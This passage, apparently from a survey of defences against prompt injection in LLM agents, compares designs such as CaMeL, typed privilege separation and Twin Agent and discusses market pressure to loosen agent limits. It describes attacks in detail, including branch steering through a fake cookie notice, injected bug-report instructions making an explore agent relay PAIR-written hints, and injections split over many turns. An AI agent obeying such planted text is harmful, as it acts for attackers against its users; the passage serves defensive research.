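On other work, stronger models do seem to cope better with a fixed plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 points on average across all models, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better model can write a better program for a task whose steps are foreseeable, but it still can't include steps that nobody could foresee.

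The most important limitation may be that Li and colleagues instructed every agent to complete its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. They did this because agents often stopped to ask when they met an unexpected step, such as a request for a password, and the task then failed because the benchmark had no user to answer. The instruction made the runs comparable, but it removed a remedy that constrained designs depend on. A restricted agent that asks, "The shop wants a code from your inbox, may I look?" could continue after one approval. The scores in the table show the share of tasks completed with no approvals, and nobody counted how many more DRIFT or Progent would have completed with one or two.

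### How the share of open-ended tasks changes the answer

Suppose a share s of the tasks people give an agent is open-ended. Then

overall utility = (1 − s) × utility on predictable tasks + s × utility on open-ended tasks

The following calculation is only an illustration. For open-ended tasks, it uses the AgentDyn scores for GPT-4o without attacks. For predictable tasks, it assumes every design completes 80%, which favors the restricted designs, given CaMeL's losses on AgentDojo.

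| Share of open-ended tasks | No defence | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/97, as in AgentDojo | 78% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| 1, as in AgentDyn | 53% | 30% | 0% |

When open-ended tasks are as common as they are in AgentDojo, a design that fails all of them trails the undefended agent by about 3 points, which a buyer might not notice. When half the tasks are open-ended, it trails by 27 points. The rows differ only in their mix of tasks.

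The formula also gives a limit on the share of tasks that can be open-ended. If a company will accept a 10-point loss of utility in exchange for security, CaMeL is acceptable if at most 19% of tasks are open-ended, and DRIFT is acceptable if at most about 43% are. These limits would be lower if the designs also lost utility on predictable tasks, and higher if users could approve unexpected steps.

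We don't know s in real use. Researchers designed the tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so neither is a sample of what people ask their agents to do. The share surely differs between products. An assistant that files invoices may hardly ever need a new plan, while an agent that repairs software may need one for most of its tasks. A company could estimate its own share from its logs by counting the completed tasks in which the agent took a step that nobody could have inferred from the request.

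Such a count would depend on how much a planner can predict. Some of AgentDyn's surprises are routine, such as the one-time passwords that its shop, its bank and its version of GitHub all require. Shops often require these, so a planner could include a branch for that step, and the shirt task would no longer count as open-ended.

### Plans with branches for using a computer

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how much prepared branches can handle in a setting that seems particularly unsuited to them. A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It normally takes a new screenshot after every action, because the same click might open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. In the researchers' version, built on CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan first and never sees the screen. A separate vision model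 answers questions about the screen while the plan runs.

Their planner was instructed to observe, verify and then act. If the task is to look up a weather forecast, the plan calls the vision model to describe the screen. Another model call checks whether the description matches a prediction, such as "a browser is open on a weather site". If it matches, the program looks for the forecast; otherwise, it follows another branch and opens the browser. The planner prepares similar branches for cookie notices, failed clicks and buttons it can't find.

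CaMeL's plans were much longer for desktop tasks. They averaged 52 lines of code and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo's tasks, but 213 lines and 39.7 branches for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. About half of each OSWorld plan never ran.

The table shows how often the planned agents succeeded when nobody attacked them. Each row covers only tasks that the same agent had already solved once without protection. A task counts as solved if at least one try succeeded.

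| Agent and plan | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, 60 tasks, basic plans | 6.7% | 18.3% | not reported |
| UI-TARS, same 60 tasks, observe-verify-act plans | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks, observe-verify-act plans | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |

With three tries, the new plans more than tripled the score of UI-TARS, a small open model. That is a large recovery for an agent whose planner can't see the screen. The branches account for only part of the gain, because the researchers also gave the planner general advice on navigating websites and programs. They developed the method by studying plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, so it may work less well elsewhere.

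Foerster and colleagues report that large models retain up to 57% of their performance and small ones improve by up to 19%. The 57% is Claude's score when it had five tries at each of the 109 tasks the unprotected agent had solved in one. With a single try, it scored 28.4%. Several tries help only if something can pick out the successful one, and on a real computer a failed try may already have sent an email or changed a file. But the unprotected agent wouldn't solve all 109 tasks on a second run, so the one-try figure somewhat overstates the loss.

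The 19% comes from UI-TARS, which scored 29.0% with plans and 24.4% without on the whole benchmark. But the planned agent had three tries and the unprotected one had one. With one try each, the planned agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, and the unprotected agent solved 60. That loss is still modest, perhaps partly because a much stronger model did the planning. On 17 tasks with five tries, GPT-5 solved 12 as the planner, Grok-4 solved 10, and seven other models solved between 4 and 6.

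A further comparison suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the planner not seeing the screen. The researchers also adapted FIDES so that the planner chose one step at a time and could get answers to yes-or-no questions about the screen. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, it solved 33.3% with one try and 66.7% with five, about the same as the complete plans. Choosing each step separately helped little because the planner still knew so little about what the previous step had done. This version also used nearly 30 times as much text as the unprotected agent, while the complete plans used about twice as much.

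Branches fail when the planner can't guess what it will find. One OSWorld task begins on the website drugs.com and asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". The site's search doesn't list a page with that title. The agent has to go through the section on medications to a list of drug categories, where natural products appear as one entry. Planners tended to leave the site and look for a different database that they knew from training. The researchers added advice to stay on the current site and explore it, which helped, but they concede that nobody can always predict how many steps such a search will take. Branches don't help when the steps themselves come from outside data, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

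They also allow the attack that Xiang and colleagues warned of, in which altered data determines which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Plans for the web nearly always include a branch that accepts a cookie notice if one appears, so Foerster and colleagues drew a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. Stealing money this way would be much harder, because the user's own task would have to include a payment and the attacker would have to mislead the vision model at least twice.

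The researchers tried two ways of catching the fake notices. One compared the vision model's answer with the structure of the page, and the other had a second model examine the screenshot. The first caught 6 of 10 attacks and the second caught 5 of 10, and each raised a false alarm on 3 of 8 harmless browser tasks. Stricter checks would have blocked more of the real cookie notices that the branches were meant to handle.

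## What is lost when agents may pass only typed values

A fixed plan fails when the agent learns something that should change its next step. A typed interface lets new information through, but only in forms the designer listed beforehand. Jacob and colleagues have measured what is lost under this restriction in their own method, type-directed privilege separation, which lets the quarantined model pass only numbers, true/false values and items from a fixed list to the privileged model. The privileged model can send the quarantined model anything, because the quarantined model cannot act.

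They built three agents, each in an ordinary and a typed version. The first shops on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, where an attacker could hide instructions in a product review. In the typed version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each rating and the number of reviews.

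The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, then either suggests other times or books the meeting. The third agent fixes bugs in real software, starting from a bug report that anyone could have written.

| Agent | Model | Test | Utility without attack, ordinary → typed | Attack success rate, ordinary → typed |
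|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 500 requests, five runs each | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 100 pairs of simulated people | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are three shopping requests and one meeting, so they are probably noise. In the third row, the agent limited to typed values fixed 42 fewer bugs than the ordinary agent, a drop of about a third.

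The shopping result is weaker evidence than it looks. WebShop scores a purchase by whether the product has the requested features and price, which the agent can find in the product description. WebShop doesn't come with reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. An agent that ignored the reviews would probably have scored about the same, so reducing the reviews to two numbers was unlikely to lower its score.

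### What the bug-fixing agent passes on

Jacob and colleagues call the typed message a handoff. For a bug, it contains:

- **The bug category**, which is one of 52 items, such as "off-by-one bug", "race condition" or "improper parsing".
- **The scope of the fix**, which is small and local, spread over several places, or complex.
- **A list of code regions**, each described by four values: the number of the file in a sorted list of the project's files, the region's role, its first line and its last line. There are eight roles, including code that may contain the bug and tests that probably cover it.

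A program converts each file number back into the file's name. Another model, the planner, then reads the handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three plans for fixing the bug. It can safely write them in ordinary English because it has never seen the bug report.

A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans in pairs and returns the number of the best one. The judge can take every sentence of the report into account, but it passes on only a number from one to three. The privileged agent then receives the handoff and the winning plan, and repairs the code.

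Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of 52 bugs to arrive at this schema. They list the difficulty of finding a good schema among the method's limitations and would like to automate the work. The extra models also add cost, which they don't measure.

### What each task needs to know

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. The simulated calendars have nine one-hour slots on each of seven days, so the number of bits in one meeting time is

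log₂ 63 ≈ 6

If the other person suggests more than one time, a yes or no for each slot can record any combination in 63 bits. The simulated people have calendars made up of the same 63 slots, so they have no reason to want any other time. The typed agent can therefore learn everything it needs to know.

The bug-fixing handoff can hold far more information than a meeting time. Its category takes 5.7 bits and its scope 1.6. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one region takes about 34 bits: 11 for the file, 3 for the role and 10 for each of its two line numbers. A handoff with three regions therefore holds about 110 bits. Yet the bug-fixing agent is the one that lost utility, so the problem is evidently the kind of information the handoff can hold rather than the amount.

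Suppose a user reports that a program reads 03/04 as 3 April, when it should be 4 March. The quarantined agent can select "improper parsing" and point to the right lines. But those lines do what their programmer intended, and the handoff has no field for what the user expected instead. The planner may guess that the order of day and month is wrong, and the judge can then pick that plan. If none of the three plans contains the right guess, the judge cannot add it.

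A designer could add a field for date order, but the next report might be about rounding or the wording of an error message, and nobody can list everything people may want software to do. Jacob and colleagues explain the loss similarly, noting that the wording of real bug reports plays a key role in repairing the bugs. They compare the typed agent's 45.0% with the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on SWE-bench Lite without a defence, and expect stronger models to help. A stronger model should be better at guessing what the code ought to do, but it would also improve the ordinary agent, so the gap between the two might not close.

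The zeros in the table cover only injected commands. For the bug-fixing agent, an attack counted as successful if the agent created a particular unwanted file. An attacker could instead write a false bug report that leads the quarantined agent to name the login code as faulty. Every value in the handoff would be valid, and the privileged agent might change code that had been working. Someone who controls the judge can make it choose the worst of the three plans but can't make it write a fourth. The shopping agent's medians are informative only if most of the reviews are honest. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as separate from prompt injection, and they didn't measure how often it works.

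### Short hints instead of types

Three of the same researchers later tried replacing types with a limit on length in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). They took the idea from video compression, which can store a frame as its difference from what the player predicts. Similarly, an agent halfway through a repair already has most of the information it needs, so one more fact from the bug report may be enough for its next step.

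Their design has two agents. The Safe Agent can act but can't read untrusted text. The Explore Agent can read everything, including the record of what the Safe Agent has done so far, but can't act. At each step, it may send the Safe Agent a short hint:

Hₜ = E(T, U, Iₜ), with the length of Hₜ at most b

Aₜ = S(T, Hₜ, Iₜ)

Here E and S are the Explore Agent and the Safe Agent, T is the trusted information, U is the untrusted text, and Iₜ is the Safe Agent's history at step t. Hₜ is the hint, b is the maximum length, and Aₜ is the action. The Safe Agent is meant to act as an ordinary agent would if it read U directly. The Explore Agent is prompted to pass on what is relevant and missing, but the system doesn't calculate how close the Safe Agent comes to this aim.

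For the date bug, the hint could be "The report expects 03/04 to mean 4 March, not 3 April." That is 54 characters long and states the fact that the typed handoff had no field for.

Hu and colleagues limited hints to 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 on the other benchmarks. DecodingTrust-Agent tests agents with business tools, in this case for customer management and finance.

| Benchmark | Model | Utility, ordinary → Twin Agent | Attack success rate, ordinary → Twin Agent |
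|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, 232 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, 60 tasks | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, same tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

The SWE-bench utility figures were apparently measured under attack, since the researchers had added an injection to the bug reports. Each AgentDojo figure corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 97 tasks, so those figures were apparently measured without an attack. It is unclear whether the DecodingTrust-Agent figures were measured under attack.

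On SWE-bench Lite, an agent whose quarantined half could send nothing fixed none of the bugs. Twin Agent fixed 145, three more than the ordinary agent. The two bug-fixing studies used different samples and somewhat different agents, so it is safer to compare each design with its own baseline. By that comparison, typed values reduced the share of bugs fixed by 23 percentage points, while hints caused no measurable reduction.

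On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 tasks to 14. The benchmark average hides this loss because utility rose in the other three environments, perhaps because the Safe Agent had less text to read. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop on Slack. One possible reason is that these tasks more often require the agent to pass on the contents of a message or web page, which may not fit into a hint.

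They also varied the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters on the bug-fixing tasks. Longer hints raised both utility and the success rate of attacks. But they measured utility on only 20 bugs, so each bug changed the score by 5 points, and the results support the direction of the trend but are weak evidence for its shape. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

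### An assumption in place of a guarantee

A program can check the length of a hint but not its effect on the model that reads it, so Twin Agent gives up the main advantage of types. Its security depends on the assumption that no short text can both get past an injection detector, which is itself a prompted language model, and persuade a leading model to misbehave. Hu and colleagues base this assumption on their experience that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long, and they say they offer no formal guarantee.

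They tested the assumption with an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used PAIR, the automated method that Zhang and Lu also used against ATrust, to write 20 malicious hints. Then they added an instruction to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of the hints word for word, and it did so every time. The detector let a malicious hint through at least once in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted in 11 cases (4.7% of the 232).

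When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, and they attribute the original failures to chance. That is plausible but not very reassuring. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would still fail about 7% of the time, and an attacker who can file many bug reports needs only one to work.

The length limit also applies to each hint, not to the whole task. Over 40 steps, the Explore Agent could send 4,000 characters, enough for a long injection sent in parts. Hu and colleagues didn't develop an attack that adapts over several turns, because it would have cost too much.

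### The dispute over output formats

Typed values may also make models reason worse, because the model has to produce them in a fixed format. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether fixed formats have this effect. If they do, the format may cause part of the bug-fixing agent's loss, separately from what the handoff leaves out.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Constrained decoding removes every next token that would break the required format, and the model chooses from the rest. This guarantees that a program can read the output.

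*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute. It tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B on reasoning tasks, with answers either in free text or in formats such as JSON. The tasks were school mathematics, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter. But on classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases, the strict format often did as well as free text or better, probably because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

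One cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response on the last-letter task, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that makes tools for structured generation. He objected mainly that the two conditions used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told the model that it must use "the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. When Kurt reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, the structured answers scored slightly higher, with 78% against 77% in mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects.

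His employer had an interest in the result, but an independent check supported it. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the pattern on Llama 3 8B, then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o-mini, where the format made little difference on two of them. On the shuffled objects task, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with a strict schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. So bad prompts explained much of the original finding, but not all.

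### Where the formatting loss comes from

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Averaged over the reasoning tasks, six open models were right 61.5% of the time in free text. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered this to 57.3%, and enforcing it with constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, lowered it to 55.7%. Most of the loss, 4.2 of 5.8 percentage points, therefore came from asking for the format.

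Accuracy probably drops because models asked for a format shorten or rearrange their visible reasoning. Letting them reason first recovered most of the loss. When the models answered freely and then converted the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and fell significantly in 2. Letting the models think in a hidden scratchpad before starting the formatted answer had a similar effect but lowered accuracy more often.

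Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training had focused on JSON.

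Strict formats hurt small models most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the format can take up a substantial part of its capacity. The model may then put a wrong answer in a valid schema, which a program will accept. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters got 15.2% of school mathematics problems right under a strict JSON format, and 39.0% when it drafted its answer in free text first. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed drafting and formatting in one pass, with the model reasoning freely until it produces a particular token that switches the constraints on.

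Two results from 2025, both cited by Lee and colleagues, are consistent with this. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a restricted class of problems, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can handle. Raspanti and colleagues found in an experiment that constrained decoding made models better at translating sentences into formal logic, a task that depends heavily on following the format.

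### When the right answer is not on the list

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the clearest account of when a constraint can do harm. Take a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let P(Y*) be the probability that it writes the correct answer Y* without constraints. At each token, the decoder removes the invalid options and scales up the rest, dividing by Zₜ, the total probability of the options that remain. If the format allows the correct answer, its probability becomes

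P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall.

Suppose a model has read Dana's email and would answer "Thursday 15:00" with probability 0.6, "Friday 09:00" with probability 0.2 and something that isn't a slot with probability 0.2. If each answer is one token, removing the invalid answers raises the probability of Thursday to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But if Dana asked for 15:15 and the list of slots has only whole hours, the probability of the right answer is zero, however well the model reasons.

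The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, so it doesn't cover a format that changes the model's reasoning. In tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constraints on the answer consistently helped when the prompts matched. For example, restricting the decoder to answers of exactly four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the last letters task from 86.8% to 89.9%. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed effects. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%. All these tests used much simpler formats than the bug-fixing handoff.

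A typed interface can make an agent less useful in two ways, each with a different remedy. If the format interferes with the model's reasoning, the designer can let the model think in free text and convert only its conclusion, which doesn't weaken security as long as the free text stays on the quarantined side. If the interface can't express the right answer, the designer has to add to the list of allowed values or let some free text through.

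The bug-fixing agent's loss looks mostly like the second kind. Its quarantined agent explores the code and reasons at length before it fills in the handoff, and recent commercial models such as GPT-5.2 seem to cope well with formats. The calendar agent, which used the older GPT-4o, also had to fill in a typed form and lost nothing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Jacob and colleagues didn't test a version that passed the same facts in free text.

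Twin Agent comes close to such a test, but it changes both the format and the timing of the messages. It sends English messages throughout the task, while the typed handoff happens once, at the start. Some of the recovered utility may come from the timing. Neither study tried sending typed values throughout the task, such as a new code region whenever the privileged agent gets stuck. That design would still have no field for what the user wants, but a program could check every message.

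## Whether competition favours unconstrained agents

A builder who keeps an agent's interface narrow may lose customers who need tasks that only a rival's less restricted agent can do. The builder would then have to loosen the limits or leave the market. If this argument is right, narrow interfaces will disappear even if most builders would prefer to keep them. People were already disputing this argument before anyone sold agents based on language models.

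### Advice and action

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by building "tool AIs", which would only provide information and let a person decide whether to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Branwen expects such systems to lose to agents for economic and technical reasons.

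The economic reason is that a person who checks every step slows down the whole process. If the person takes up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes s times faster, then by Amdahl's law the process as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This factor can't exceed 1/h, however large s gets. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so better software can at most double the firm's speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival that removes the person.

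People may also stop being useful for checking agents' work. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding the games.

The technical reason is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to look at, which data to request and how long to keep computing. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

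Branwen compares an AI that can act with one that can't, but an agent with a narrow interface can act by itself within its limits. A program can check a payment against a policy in a fraction of a second, so by Amdahl's law, human approvals limit an agent's speed much more than automatic checks do. Replacing approvals with automatic checks, as Kolluri and colleagues intended with Prudentia, removes the bottleneck that Branwen describes.

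An agent that can send any text can do everything that an agent limited to sending one of 45 calendar slots can do. But the extra options help only if the agent chooses well among them, and in a prompt injection an attacker influences that choice. For example, a user may be better off if the agent can't send their files to any address.

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that today's AI companies build agents because users want them. It also claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their makers intend.

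### Services with one job

Drexler (2019) takes the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that customers want specific services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. He therefore expects advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services, and sees little practical reason to build an all-purpose agent with open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent can be a service if its task has limits.

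Drexler proposes handling requests that nobody foresaw with a service that develops new services. If a customer needed something that no existing service offered, it would produce a new one, which somebody could test before release. Each agent could stay narrow because the flexibility would lie in the process that builds the agents. Agents using the Agora protocol did something similar on a small scale when they negotiated a format for a new kind of message.

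Drexler also gives two reasons why competition might favour narrow systems. First, when developers optimise a system for a bounded task, they constrain it more tightly, because anything it does outside the task wastes resources. Second, a company that runs many copies of an agent can pool their experience. With N copies, it collects a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and training each copy costs 1/N as much.

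Human advice also takes less effort per user when agents share updates. If 100,000 booking assistants share updates, the builder can fix a missing option after the first few users run into it. An incomplete list then causes each user very little trouble, provided that the same cases keep coming up, but the cases in bug reports often don't recur.

Drexler accepts that the need for speed will favour direct AI control in financial trading and missile defence. For slower decisions with higher stakes, he expects people to keep control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Branwen's chess example counts against this, since the players also had excellent options and eventually contributed mainly errors. But chess has an agreed definition of winning, whereas a company's choice of which business to enter depends partly on what its owners want,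 which a better planner can't decide for them.

Later developments partly support both Branwen and Drexler. Companies now sell agents that take actions, as Branwen expected. Drexler expected systems made of many components with different skills, but today one general-purpose model can read email, write code and plan a purchase. Because its skills don't confine it to one job, any confinement has to come from the interface. Designs such as the two-model split still follow Drexler's pattern of separate parts with limited roles, even when every part runs on the same model.

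Drexler also names cases his argument doesn't cover. Somebody may build an agent to make as much money as possible by any means, which he considers particularly difficult to deal with. Such an agent has no bounded task to focus on. He also warns that competition for market share can reward systems that please people while harming them.

### When dropping limits pays

A small model, meant only as an illustration, helps show when competition favours dropping limits. It pays the builder to drop them if

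g > e × p × L

Here g is the extra revenue from an unrestricted agent, p is the added chance of an incident, L is the harm an incident does, and e is the share of that harm the builder bears, for example through refunds, lawsuits and lost business.

Suppose that, per customer per year, g is $100, p is 1% and L is $20,000. The expected harm is then $200, twice the builder's extra revenue from dropping the limits. If the builder bears 30% of that harm, dropping the limits brings in $100 and costs $60, so it is profitable. If the builder bears 60%, the cost rises to $120 and the builder loses money. It breaks even at e = 0.5. These figures don't prove that everyone would be better off with the limits, because customers may value the extra abilities at more than the $100 they pay for them.

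Competition changes g, the extra revenue a builder gets from dropping its agent's limits. While rivals keep their limits, a builder who drops them only gains some customers. Once rivals have dropped theirs, a builder who keeps them also loses existing customers, so g might grow to $150. That exceeds the $120 share of the harm borne by the builder who bears 60% of it, so that builder would now drop its limits too, although it wouldn't have done so first. The same market could settle with every agent restricted or with none. A rule that binds every builder can keep the limits in place, because nobody then loses customers by obeying it.

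The extra revenue from removing constraints can also be close to zero. The calendar agent lost nothing measurable when it had to use typed values, so its builder would gain little by removing them. Customers may even pay more for the restricted agent if they would have to approve every action of an unrestricted one.

Liability raises e. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, gave an example in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

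But no court can make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose the 1% chance is that a single attack works on all of a company's 100,000 customers, causing $2 billion in total harm. If the company has only $50 million, it can pay at most 2.5% of that, so its expected cost is $5 per customer. The company then easily profits from dropping the limits, even if the law holds it liable for all of the harm.

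Insurance can help with this, because an insurer with enough money charges for the risk every year, before anything has gone wrong. But insurance only changes the builder's decision if the premium depends on the agent's limits, and an insurer that can't distinguish a restricted agent from an unrestricted one will charge both builders the same. Checkable limits make the distinction easier, because an outside expert can read and test a policy that a program enforces. Verifying that a model's training will make it resist an attack is much harder.

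Informed buyers lower g. In the case where the builder bears 30% of the harm, suppose customers bear 50% and outsiders 20%. A customer who knows this expects to lose $100 a year with the unrestricted agent and will pay $100 less for it, which cancels the builder's extra revenue. The outsiders' expected loss of $40 still doesn't affect anyone's decision. For a booking assistant, the outsiders include Dana, who never chose to use the assistant but whose emails it might leak.

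### Security that buyers cannot observe

Most buyers aren't this well informed. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen in such markets. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars prefer not to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

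The same could happen with agents. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for an agent with effective limits and $60 for one without, but can't tell them apart. If half the agents on sale are of each kind, buyers will pay about $80 for either. If the restricted agent costs $90 to provide, its builder will leave the market, even though buyers would have paid $100 if they could identify it. The price will then fall to $60.

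Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to software, where buyers have little reason to pay for protection they can't judge. He added that many software markets reward whoever grows fastest, because each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. A company trying to dominate such a market also needs outside developers to write programs for its product, and security controls make their work harder. The company therefore has good reason to release its product early and improve security later. Information-flow control could meet the same resistance, because somebody has to label the data each tool returns.

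A buyer who tries an agent for a week can count the tasks it completes but will probably not see an attack, so a warning in the prompt may look as good as a policy enforced by a program.

Akerlof discussed institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. In the illustration above, a promise to compensate customers and outsiders in full would cost the builder of an unrestricted agent $200 a year per customer, and the builder of a restricted agent less. Buyers could therefore infer something about an agent's limits from its builder's willingness to make the promise. This again assumes that the builder has the money to keep it.

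Independent audits could help too, but an auditor would have to judge whether a policy is good. The FIDES policies in the APPA experiment were poorly suited to their tasks, and a certificate showing only that an agent has a policy would not distinguish them from much better ones.

### Strict web pages and confined phone apps

Strict limits have lost to looser ones before. Around 2000, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter language called XHTML. XHTML followed the rules of XML, which require a program to stop processing a document at the first syntax error, so one missing tag could replace a whole page with an error message. Existing pages were full of such errors, and browsers displayed them anyway by guessing what the author had meant.

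In 2002, W3C published a first draft of XHTML 2, which was incompatible with earlier versions of HTML. In 2004, people from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera started extending ordinary HTML instead, and their work became HTML5. W3C announced in 2009 that it would stop working on XHTML 2.

People bought billions of iPhones and Android phones even though these restricted apps more than desktop computers did. Apple's App Store and Google's Android both launched in 2008, and both systems confined every app to a "sandbox". An app could use its own files but not those of other apps, and the system controlled its access to things such as the user's location. On desktop computers at the time, a program could usually read all of the user's files. The sandbox ruled out some useful apps. Until 2014, for example, iPhone users couldn't install a different keyboard for use in all their apps.

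Browsers and phone apps differed in who could remove the limits. Any browser maker could choose to tolerate errors, and its users would then see more working pages than users of a strict browser. An app developer couldn't leave the sandbox, because the phone's operating system enforced it, and the same limits applied to competing apps. In terms of the model, a single developer had no extra revenue to gain from removing the limits.

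Strict parsing also threatened to break billions of existing web pages, while confining apps on the new phones could break few because few existed yet. Strict pages mainly helped people who wrote software to process them, whereas confinement let phone users install an app from an unknown company at less risk.

Apple's experience with the Mac suggests that enforcement mattered. From 2012, Apple required programs in the Mac App Store to use a sandbox, but developers could still sell unsandboxed programs on their own websites, and some did. In 2014, for example, the software company Panic took Coda, its program for building websites, out of the store because of problems with the sandbox. The comparison is imperfect because Mac users already relied on programs written without a sandbox.

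HTML5's success was also only partly a victory for open-endedness, because its standard specifies, step by step, what structure a browser must build from any sequence of characters, including a badly written page. HTML5 therefore accepts any input, but the effect of that input is fully defined. TACIT comes close to this for agents, since it accepts free-form programs and checks what they could do.

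A company that sells an agent is like the browser makers if it can remove the limits itself, and like the app developers if the services its agent connects to enforce the same permissions on every agent.

### Messages made of numbers

Competition could also push agents towards channels that are harder to check than English. When a language model reads text, it computes lists of numbers for each token and stores them in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new word. Researchers have begun to pass these numbers between models instead of written messages.

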